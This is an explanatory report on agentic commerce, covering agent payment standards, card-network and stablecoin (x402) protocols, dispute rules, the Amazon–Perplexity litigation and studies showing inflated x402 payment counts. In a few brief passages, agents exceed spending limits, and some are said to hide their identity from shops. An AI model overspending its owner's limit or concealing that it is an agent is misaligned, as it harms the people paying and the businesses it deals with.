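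FIDO has given the work to two groups. One, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how users delegate authority to agents and how services recognise an agent acting for a particular user. The other writes specifications for payments and has chairs from Mastercard and Visa. Involving both card companies should make a common standard more likely, since a shop that accepts both cards would not want two kinds of proof.

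The FIDO Alliance's status page, *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a foundation that the payments group will evaluate and develop further. Version 0.2 of AP2 is therefore Google's contribution to a future FIDO standard, and the roles, mandates and error codes could still change. The page's wording is more cautious than that of FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, who argues that the industry already has the means to close the trust gap around AI agents.

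The work was still going on in September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, had published its own draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments by 30 September. Card companies, banks and shops don't routinely share what a consumer told an agent to buy. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo is still developing a way for them to do so.

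### A specification with few visible users

AP2's rules and sample code are public, but they don't show that people use it to buy things. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the sample agents work with imitation payment companies, and places fully delegated purchases "in the near future". In 2026, Aviv and colleagues looked for a complete public deployment to test, found none, and built their own. Private trials may exist, and a public deployment may have launched since then.

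Shops can already advertise support for AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online catalogues and checkouts. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, once a shop and an agent's platform agree to use mandates for a purchase, neither may switch back to an unprotected checkout. The protection is useful only if both sides support it, and a shop that lists the feature may never have received an order that uses it.

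Better evidence would be the number of real-money purchases that agents completed while their users were away, the number that a check refused, and the number that users later disputed. No such figures for AP2 appear to be public. The number of refusals would be especially informative, because a system that sends half its ticket buyers back to approve the basket would save them much less time than the 19 seconds in the documentation suggest.

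## Shopping agents on card networks: approvals, refusals and refunds

AP2 has no rules for who pays when a purchase goes wrong. Card networks have such rules, but they wrote them for people who make their own purchases. Since 2025, OpenAI, Mastercard and Visa have been working to let agents buy things under those rules, usually by keeping the buyer's approval and changing how the shop receives the card details.

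### From the request to the bank's answer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments on 13 November 2026. Suppose a user who has already added a card asks a dot, one of OpenAI's personal agents, for an espresso grinder under $150, and it finds one for $140. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, she reviews the item, the total and the selected card, then approves with Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details.

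The shop's payment provider then asks the bank that issued the card to authorise $140, and the bank accepts or declines, normally within seconds. Acceptance only reserves the money. Settlement usually follows a day or more later, so the shop can cancel the order before then without having to issue a refund.

The agent searches and fills in the forms, but the purchase can't finish until the user approves it. OpenAI expects to eventually let users approve purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, a category or a period.

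OpenAI claims in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that its wallet is the first to hide card details from agents and require a security check for every purchase. So far, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with an eligible American card can use it. OpenAI also reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, but that figure includes people who use the chatbot for any purpose. DoorDash and Uber have received relatively few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

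### Instant Checkout and its one-use token

OpenAI's earlier attempt, Instant Checkout, kept the whole sale inside the chat. It opened in September 2025 for purchases from Etsy sellers in the US and used the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a standard OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe. When the user was ready to buy a product she had asked for, Stripe supplied a checkout in the conversation. She confirmed the delivery details and paid, so a person approved these purchases too.

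Under its *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the buyer's card details to the shop's payment provider with an allowance that specifies the merchant, checkout, currency, maximum amount and expiry time. The provider returns a single-use token that works only within those limits. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which charges it.

According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets the maximum from what the user has selected. If the grinder costs $140 with delivery and the shop tries to charge $160, the token should fail. But the allowance refers to the checkout without describing the goods, so it can't detect the wrong grinder in the basket. The user has to notice the mistake on the screen.

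OpenAI also sends the provider warnings about possible fraud, such as a score for card testing, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers. OpenAI is not the merchant of record, the business responsible for the sale. The shop and its payment provider handle settlement, refunds and chargebacks. A chargeback is a refund that the buyer's bank forces through the card network.

OpenAI narrowed the feature in March 2026. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility" the company wanted. Shops would use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products.

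Sales also seem to have been poor. According to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), Walmart's Daniel Danker told WIRED that the conversion rate for purchases inside ChatGPT was about a third of the rate for those redirected to Walmart's website. The comparison is fair only if both routes offered similar goods to similar people, and Walmart has its own reasons to prefer its website. But Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) also describes the results as lacklustre.

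Few shops had joined. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that, of Shopify's millions of merchants, a dozen were using the feature according to The Information and closer to 30 according to Shopify. Baskets with several items were planned but not available at launch, so someone who wanted a grinder and a bag of coffee would have had to check out twice.

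OpenAI did not remove Instant Checkout entirely. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* notes that the company's documentation still offered it to approved partners. Walmart moved to an app inside ChatGPT that links to the customer's Walmart account and uses Walmart's payments. Most merchants with such apps appear to send buyers to their own sites to pay, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce*. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT turns hours of searching into seconds covers only choosing a product.

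### How Mastercard and Visa recognise an agent

A shop that receives an order from an unfamiliar program wants to know whom the program represents. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for consumers' agents in April 2025. It combines card tokens with authentication and a record of what the consumer wanted, and it can use Verifiable Intent for that record. The Paypers describes one live purchase, in which an agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions the consumer had given in advance. Antom, the merchant-payments business of Ant International, supported the sale. The purchase shows that the parts work together, but not how often such payments fail.

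Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026 to handle large numbers of small, fast payments between programs. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) repeats Mastercard's example of an agent that sets up an online shop by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. The business gives its agent a credential and decides what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. The service enforces those limits when the agent pays. If a seller persuades an agent with a $200 limit to buy a $250 hosting plan, the payment should fail.

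Mastercard says the service, which started with more than 30 partners, can handle payments at machine speed. In the Singapore pilot with Antom, reported in November 2026, an agent bought digital services within limits that a business had set. The Paypers does not give response times or the number of purchases or refusals, so the pilot is evidence that the controls can work but does not yet support the claim about speed.

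Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies earlier, when the agent arrives at the shop's website. The agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web request. The shop, or a company that filters the shop's traffic, checks the signature against a published key to confirm that Visa recognises the agent. The request also indicates whether the agent has come to browse or to pay. The protocol leaves spending limits to the card token and the issuing bank.

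| System | What identifies the agent | Who sets the limit | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI's signed request to the payment provider | OpenAI, from what the user selected | The payment provider's token |
| ChatGPT Wallet | A signed web request, if the shop checks it | The user, who approves each total | The approval screen, before the network issues a token |
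| Agent Pay for Machines | A credential from the business | The business | The point of payment |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A signed web request that Visa's key directory can confirm | Nobody, within the protocol | Outside the protocol, at the token or bank |

A valid signature shows the shop which company's agent has arrived. If a thief takes over a user's account, the agent will have the same signature, so the later payment checks still matter.

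### Banks, fraud filters and European authentication

The issuing bank checks that the card is valid, that enough money or credit is available, and that the payment doesn't look fraudulent. It normally sees the amount and the shop but not the individual goods, so it can't spot the wrong grinder either.

Shops run their own fraud checks, which often look for signs of automation, such as a form completed in two seconds. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that these checks may still block purchases made with ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention companies, including Forter and Riskified, to help their systems recognise these orders. It also advises shops to set their firewalls to accept signed requests. Thieves will imitate agents if shops relax their filters for anything that behaves like one.

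In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive adds a check designed to involve the buyer, called strong customer authentication. It normally requires two of three independent kinds of proof: something the buyer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication must also apply to a specific amount and payee. The UK has similar rules.

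Approving a finished basket easily meets this requirement, but approving conditions in advance doesn't fit it well. When the user in the AP2 example signed her €120 limit, nobody knew that the payment would be €114 to North Tickets. The bank may therefore ask her to authenticate the purchase itself, unless an exemption applies.

Payments of up to €30 are exempt from authentication until the buyer reaches a limit on the number or total value of purchases since last authenticating. Larger payments can be exempt if they look low-risk and the payment provider's fraud rate is low enough. For a €114 online card payment, that rate can't exceed 0.06 per cent, and the issuing bank can still require authentication. The rules also treat some payments that a merchant starts, such as a variable monthly bill, differently if the customer authenticated the original agreement. That works for a contract with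 one phone company, but less well when an agent is choosing between sellers.

Some businesses that receive payments also want an approval step. GoCardless, which sells bank-payment services, surveyed 300 UK businesses about accepting payments from customers' agents. Its report, *What businesses really think about agentic payments* (2026), found that 40 per cent wanted to approve every payment action themselves. Another 27 per cent would let an agent change payment schedules within the business's rules, and 21 per cent would accept recurring permissions in advance if they were capped.

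The survey comes from a vendor, GoCardless, which uses it to argue that bank payments with agreed limits suit agents. The businesses were also describing what they would want from a service still at an early stage. Their preference could take a lot of time. A gym with 5,000 members that spent ten seconds approving each monthly payment would need about 14 hours a month. Although they wanted control, many of the businesses were still open to using agents, and over 60 per cent rated their likelihood of testing an early prototype within six months at seven or more out of ten.

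### Amazon's refusal of Perplexity's agent

A shop can also turn an agent away before it reaches the checkout. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant an identifying user-agent string (the label a browser sends to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

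Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping tools in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and California's equivalent. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that in March 2026 a district judge found "strong evidence" of a violation and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, suspended the ban during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

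The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. In the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the store. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity.

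WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this decision as the first federal appeals ruling on the subject. But the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. A court might rule differently on an agent that browsed entirely from its developer's servers, without the user's computer.

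Judge Milan Smith also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Two civil-liberties organisations, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Perplexity says users should be able to choose their own AI, and accuses Amazon of wanting customers who will look at its advertising. Amazon says outside agents create security risks and should respect a shop's decision not to take part.

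The appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. According to Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, the district judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable.

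*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had trimmed the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether Amazon should win those claims.

The August decision doesn't require Amazon to make its site work for agents. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, and showed Muse users a message about breaking the store's terms. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also has a commercial interest in blocking Muse, since it offers its own shopping agent, Alexa.

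A signed request would have made Muse easier to identify, but also easier to block. Visa's protocol is useful to an agent's developer when shops welcome agents, but a developer that expects shops to refuse its agent has less reason to sign requests.

### Refunds and dispute windows

If the grinder arrives broken and the shop refuses a refund, the user can ask her card company for a chargeback. The shop may contest it with evidence such as the product description or a delivery record. Her deadline for requesting one depends on the country, the card and the complaint.

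| Rule | What it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Fair Credit Billing Act | Credit-card billing errors, including charges for undelivered goods | 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement with the error |
| US Regulation E | Unauthorised debit-card payments | 60 days after the bank sends the statement, though waiting can increase the customer's loss |
| Visa and Mastercard dispute rules | Most claims of fraud, non-delivery or defective goods | Usually 120 days, with a starting date that depends on the complaint |
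| EU payment law | Unauthorised or incorrectly executed payments | Without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the payment |
| EU consumer law | Returning most goods bought online, for any reason | 14 days after delivery |

Card networks generally give the customer's bank 120 days to start a chargeback, so the customer needs to complain sooner. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, the card company then has up to two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute, so a user might wait three months for an answer about an order that an agent placed in less than a minute.

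The 14-day right of return is particularly useful when an agent has chosen badly, because the buyer doesn't have to prove anything is wrong with the product. It doesn't cover some purchases, including concert tickets for a particular date. The US has no general federal right to return goods bought online just because the buyer dislikes them.

### When an authorised agent buys the wrong thing

Card disputes are designed for problems such as a stolen card or a broken grinder. They fit less well when the shop sends what it advertised but the agent has misunderstood its user. OpenAI says existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes, and The Paypers gives defective items as an example. A grinder that works but is useless for espresso isn't defective, and if the user approved the purchase on her phone, the record of her approval will probably help the shop.

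Without that final approval, the question is whether the agent had permission to pay. The official commentary on Regulation E has a rule about lending debit cards to people that could disadvantage customers if applied to agents. A customer who gives someone a debit card and permission to use it is liable even if that person exceeds the permission, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Someone who lends a nephew her card for $50 of groceries can't use the regulation's protection against unauthorised transfers to recover the $300 he spends on games.

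The commentary was written with people in mind, and applying it to software would raise new questions. If a court applied it, a user whose agent ignored a $150 limit could have to pay for the whole purchase. A limit that the card network enforces would then be much more valuable than the same limit in the agent's instructions. Similarly, the protection against unauthorised use in US credit-card rules doesn't cover purchases by someone with actual or apparent authority.

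Under EU law, payers can challenge a payment they did not consent to. If a payer had signed a €120 limit, a €400 charge would be easy to challenge, but a €114 charge for tickets on the wrong night would be much harder, because the payment itself was within the limit.

Neither ACP nor the chargeback process requires an agent's developer to pay for the agent's mistakes, so the developer pays only if its own terms, another agreement or a court requires it. Suppose OpenAI's agent misreads a shop's accurate description of the $140 grinder and buys one the user can't use. If the user wins the dispute, the shop returns the $140 and may also lose the delivery cost and a dispute fee, although it did nothing wrong. If the shop wins, the user doesn't get her $140 back.

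There is a good argument for making developers share these losses, because they, unlike the shops, can improve the agents. Sharing the losses would also encourage developers to make their agents ask for approval more often, and some buyers who had changed their minds would blame the agent. The thresholds the DRCF wants for consulting the user could prevent some mistaken purchases, but someone would still have to pay for the rest.

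Mastercard focuses on proving what the user told the agent to do. Joyce Bo, who runs its core payments business in Asia Pacific, says agents can already complete payments and that building trust is the more pressing challenge. But a record of the user's instructions, like an AP2 mandate, doesn't help much when the instruction was "a good espresso grinder under $150" and the two sides disagree about what "good" meant.

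Chargebacks also require payment through a card network. Mastercard says that Agent Pay for Machines can support both cards and stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. A business that lets its agent use both would need to check its refund rights for each.

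## x402: paying inside a web request

Card networks work well for a $140 espresso grinder but badly for very small purchases. If a program pays one cent by card to read a web page, the seller could owe far more than a cent in fees. x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets the program pay with a stablecoin as part of its request for the page. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved in 1997. According to Visa, fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, so the code went unused and websites relied on advertising instead.

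### Buying one web page

Firecrawl, which extracts text from websites, charges one cent per query through x402, according to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. Suppose an agent comparing office chairs needs Firecrawl to read a manufacturer's page.

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402 and a machine-readable quote, which gives the price, the currency and the address to pay.
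3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation to transfer one cent in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, an intermediary that checks the signature and the wallet's balance. As Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* explains, this check moves no money.
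5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and pays the network's fee. The program that controls USDC checks the signature again and transfers the cent.
6. The server returns the text with a receipt.

The sample authorisation in the documentation for Avalanche, one of the blockchains that support x402, shows what the agent signs. It names the payer and the payee, sets the amount at 10,000 units (one cent, because USDC has six decimal places), and includes a number that works only once. It must be submitted within 65 seconds, after which it is no longer valid.

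With x402, an agent with a funded wallet can buy from a seller it has never dealt with, if the seller accepts x402. Without it, a person would usually have to open an account with Firecrawl, enter a card and give the agent a secret key before the agent's first query.

### Two seconds or thirteen minutes

On the Avalanche blockchain, the whole process reportedly takes about 2 to 2.3 seconds, from the first request to settlement. About one second of that is the wait for finality, the point after which nobody can reverse the transfer. Stellar, a competing blockchain, reportedly settles payments in under five seconds. Both figures come from organisations promoting their own networks.

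Most x402 payments run on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. Base normally adds a block of transactions every two seconds, but it can send a preliminary confirmation sooner. CryptoSlate's *AI agents can now pay APIs with USDC in 200 ms* reports that this confirmation typically takes 300 to 500 milliseconds, including network delays.

A developer's forum post, *X402 payment verification latency*, reports that a typical purchase on Base takes 2 to 3 seconds, though the payment takes about 13 minutes to become final on Ethereum, the older blockchain that secures Base. A normal request with a secret key takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, according to the same post. These are one person's measurements, but they suggest that x402 is much slower than using an existing account. It is still much faster than opening a new one.

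Sellers decide how long to wait before delivering. Fireblocks, which sells software for handling digital assets, lets merchants settle the payment first or deliver immediately and settle in the background. A cautious seller can also wait for several more blocks, in case the network discards the one containing the payment. In simulations for *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), waiting for 12 blocks instead of three raised the median delay from 6.0 to 25.1 seconds. Few sellers would wait that long for a one-cent payment, but some might when selling a $500 dataset.

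### The wallet as a spending limit

The agent's software holds the signing key, so no person has to act on any payment. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that this leaves no place for a confirmation step or review queue.

The owner gives permission earlier, when someone puts money in the wallet. A wallet holding $50 can't lose more than $50, but that is enough for 5,000 queries at a cent each. An agent stuck in a loop, sending one query every two seconds, would spend it all in under three hours. If it sent 100 queries every two seconds, the money would last less than two minutes. An owner who sets the wallet to refill automatically removes this limit.

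Wallet software can add tighter rules. A Lead Bank engineer interviewed in *The x402 protocol and agentic commerce* (Sava, 2026) lists spending limits, expiry times and approved destinations. For the chair search, the owner might allow payments only to Firecrawl, up to $2 a day. Like AP2's checks, these rules need to run outside the language model. An x402 payment doesn't by itself contain a signed record of what the owner permitted, but AP2 can add one.

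The facilitator can also refuse a payment, but it does so after checking whether the agent can pay and doesn't check whether the agent needs the page. If it refuses, the seller may be able to use another facilitator or submit the authorisation itself.

### Refunds and free deliveries

If Firecrawl returned a blank page, it could refund the cent with a new payment. The buyer can't force a refund, because x402 has no equivalent of a card chargeback and a final transfer can't be reversed. The buyer could only ask the seller for the money or sue, and a cent isn't worth suing over. A dishonest seller could therefore collect $5,000 by charging 500,000 buyers a cent each and delivering nothing, and no single buyer would lose enough to make complaining worthwhile.

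Visa says there is "no settled way to unwind a payment" when money has passed through a chain of agents. If the chair-searching agent had paid a research agent, which had then paid Firecrawl, a refund from Firecrawl would go to the research agent. The original buyer would still need to recover the money from that agent.

The security problems researchers have found mostly hurt sellers. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, trace several of them to the gap between checking a payment and settling it. A dishonest buyer could use a payment for one item to get a different item at the same price, get several deliveries for one payment, or make a seller do work for a payment that never settles. In the worst tests, the attacker got everything without paying properly. The researchers reported the flaws to the affected companies and proposed fixes.

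Settling before delivery removes some of these risks but makes honest buyers wait. It also doesn't help a seller that misprices its work. An AI service that charges only for the text it returns can lose money on a question that requires a lot of hidden reasoning but has a short answer. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* proves that no price based only on visible output can both be fair to honest users and fully prevent such losses.

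Buyers can lose money too. If the blockchain confirms a payment after the seller's server has stopped waiting for it, the buyer may have paid for a page they never receive.

### Following the money on Base

x402's supporters often cite the number of payments as evidence that agents have started to trade with one another. The most thorough test of that claim comes from Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a study by university researchers in Hong Kong and mainland China. They examined Base for 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

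Blockchains don't label x402 payments, so the researchers counted a USDC transfer only if it used the signed-authorisation method and came through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44,121,383.81, an average of about 32 cents each.

They then tried to identify payments between independent parties. The usual signs of a bot, high volume and regular timing, were little help because real agents are bots too. The researchers instead traced who had funded the paying wallets and where the recipients sent the money. They grouped wallets together if, for example, the same source had funded all of them and had few dealings with other wallets. They excluded exchanges as a basis for grouping because an exchange funds thousands of unrelated customers.

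| What the records show | Share of payments | Value | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked cluster | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed: the researchers found no link | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% | 63 cents |

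The 32-cent average therefore describes very little real shopping. Fictitious payments pull it up and tiny internal ones pull it down.

Three wallets produced almost all the self-payments. They paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster centred on a payment service called lnpay. One source gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address, averaging just over a cent each. About 98 per cent of the money that reached this address went back to the original source.

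Ling and colleagues don't accuse lnpay of faking its business. A company that manages wallets for many customers might make such transfers to record real orders, using the blockchain as its internal ledger. Even so, the transfers can't be counted as millions of independent purchases. When the researchers treated every cluster supported by only one clue as genuine, the fictitious and internal share of payments fell from 85 to 72 per cent.

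The value of genuine, independent trade lies between $187,861 and $20.3 million, according to the study. The upper figure includes everything the researchers couldn't prove fictitious, so it counts lnpay's transfers as real sales. Excluding the internal payments lowers the maximum to $12.8 million. The lower figure covers only unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue.

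The true amount could be more than a hundred times the lower figure, because businesses can sell through x402 without joining the catalogue. But the lower figure could itself include purchases that sellers made from themselves, using wallets that the researchers failed to link to them.

The catalogue gives another reason to expect modest sales. It advertised 25,163 services on Base, but they used only 811 payment addresses. Of those, 624 had received a payment and 249 had received at least $10. Two addresses accounted for more than three-quarters of the listings and had received about $2,234 between them.

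### How to make 136 million payments for $355,583

A wallet that holds one dollar can pay that dollar to itself a million times. The blockchain then shows a million payments totaling $1 million, and the wallet still holds its dollar. The only real cost is the network fee, which the facilitator normally pays.

Ling and colleagues estimated that fee at about a quarter of a cent. At that rate, reproducing every settlement in the study would cost $355,583 in fees. The estimate is based on only 39 sampled transactions, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from $96,000 to $554,000. A larger sample, spread over the whole period, gave $142,996. Even the highest figure is only about 1.3% of the $44.1 million in recorded payments.

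Sellers also have reasons to inflate the count. Public rankings list x402 services by number of transactions, and some crypto tokens are marketed by pointing to the activity of the associated service. A seller that appears busy might attract customers or investors.

On 1 January 2026, Coinbase, which had relayed 64 per cent of the settlements in the study, started charging for each one. Daily payments dropped by an estimated 684,000 at that point, the largest lasting fall in the data. Some of the large groups of wallets were shutting down around the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall the fee caused.

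The earlier growth came from existing wallets paying more often, not from new customers. Nearly four-fifths of all the payments in the study took place in November and December 2025, but the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December.

### What the other counts include

Several companies have published their own totals. CoinMarketCap's *Could AI Agents Be Crypto's First Real Mass Adoption Use Case?* repeats figures from Keyrock, a firm that trades cryptocurrencies, and attributes all the payments to AI agents. The table compares Keyrock's figures with three counts of x402 payments.

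| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Average | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents | University researchers |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents | Visa commissioned and paid for it |
| Hodge | From May 2025, published in September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents | TRM Labs, analysing the data itself |
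| Keyrock, via CoinMarketCap | Year to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents | A crypto trading firm |

The Visa total is lower partly because Artemis, a data company, removed the test payments and self-dealing it could identify. The remaining 109.6 million payments probably still include many that Ling and colleagues would call internal.

Visa also says that the average payment is "a fraction of a cent", but its own totals of $15.0 million and 109.6 million payments give an average of about 14 cents. Visa may have meant the typical payment, which can be far below the average when a few transfers are large. The difference matters to Visa's argument that such payments need a new system, because a fixed card fee is a serious problem at 14 cents but a worse one at a fraction of a cent.

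Levine, an investment partner at a16z crypto, found an even wider spread of estimates for a single 30-day period. Bloomberg had reported $24 million in agent payments, citing x402's own website. Blockchain data showed about $3 million, and Artemis's filter cut that to $1.6 million. Levine's venture-capital firm invests in cryptocurrency businesses, so he had little reason to choose the lowest estimate.

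TRM's screening was simpler than the Hong Kong team's. It removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money, $25.62 million, remained. As Hodge describes these tests, they would not exclude a seller whose 337 customers had all received their money from one source, so the remaining sum is better read as a rough maximum for real commerce than as an estimate.

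### An agent and a script leave the same record

Even when a purchase is genuine, the buyer may not be an AI agent. A ten-line script could buy a weather forecast every morning at six, and an AI agent planning a picnic could buy the same forecast at the same price. In both cases the blockchain records the two addresses, the amount and the time, but not how the buyer decided. The script's purchase can therefore count as an agent-to-agent transaction, although no AI agent took part.

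Hodge tried to separate the two by wallet behaviour. The looser test counted wallets whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required the wallet to keep up this pattern for months, and either to appear in a public register of agents or to have paid more than one seller. Depending on the test, between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the screened money came from wallets that passed, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million.

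Hodge acknowledges that an agent that only buys one-cent pages from Firecrawl would look like a script under these tests. The tests would also misclassify a script that buys from several sellers at different prices.

The register doesn't help much either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it on three blockchains and found that only 3 to 15 per cent of entries had both a valid description file and a working service address. Most of the rest were placeholders.

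The timing of the more believable payments is a small clue that people started many of the tasks behind them, even if software made the payments. Ling and colleagues found that wallets in the fictitious group paid at an almost constant rate around the clock, while wallets that bought from advertised services and didn't belong to a known cluster were usually much busier at some hours than at others. A daily rhythm would fit the customers Levine describes, such as sales teams whose agents look up contact details for a few cents.

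### Forty members and the autumn figures

Large companies have backed x402 despite the small sums. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects, launched the x402 Foundation to manage the protocol, which Coinbase had handed over. Its 40 members included Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon Web Services and Stripe. Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, joined in September, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026). The foundation wants x402 to support cards as well as stablecoins. Joining is a small commitment for these companies compared with the risk of missing a new way to pay, so the membership list is weak evidence that they expect heavy use soon.

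Stripe has also built an alternative, the Machine Payments Protocol, with the blockchain company Tempo and contributions from Visa. It too lets programs buy services from each other, and it can settle in stablecoins or ordinary money. According to Visa, it handled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 payments in its first few weeks, from mid-March 2026. The average payment was about 22 cents, again well above a fraction of a cent. The sample is too small and too early to show whether businesses will prefer it.

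In October, PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that agents were using cryptocurrency more and that this was a sign of a practical market. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, also reported rapid growth, citing the analytics company Chainalysis, which counted about 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September.

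That is a running total, which can't fall even if people stop using the system. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million by 23 June. If the two counts followed the same rules, Base added only 1.8 million payments over the summer, or about 18,000 a day, compared with 145,500 a day in the first half of the year. The counts may well be based on different lists of facilitators, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. Still, the new total isn't good evidence of rapid growth.

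Hodge's September analysis supports the same conclusion. The number of wallets that behaved like agents rose in the spring, peaked in the middle of the year and then fell. Together, these wallets moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

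## Quoine v B2C2 and the law of contracts made by programs

Nobody can reverse a final x402 payment, but Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, could reverse trades on its own platform. In April 2017, software run by a trading company called B2C2 sold ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, on Quoine for about 250 times its market price in bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the trades were binding contracts and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

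The programs on both sides followed fixed rules and used no language model. But no person saw the price before the programs agreed on it. The judges knew of no earlier case in which anyone had used one side's mistake as a defence to a contract made by trading algorithms.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

B2C2 was a market maker, continuously offering to buy and sell currencies and earning the small difference between its two prices. Quoine was also a market maker, and estimated that it did about 98 per cent of the market-making on its own platform. Quoine's software based its prices on those on other exchanges.

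The Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), traces the trouble to 13 April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords for security reasons and forgot to update its pricing software. The software lost its connection to the other exchanges and stopped placing orders. Quoine received no warning because such alerts were switched off. Over the next six days, traders used up most of the remaining orders.

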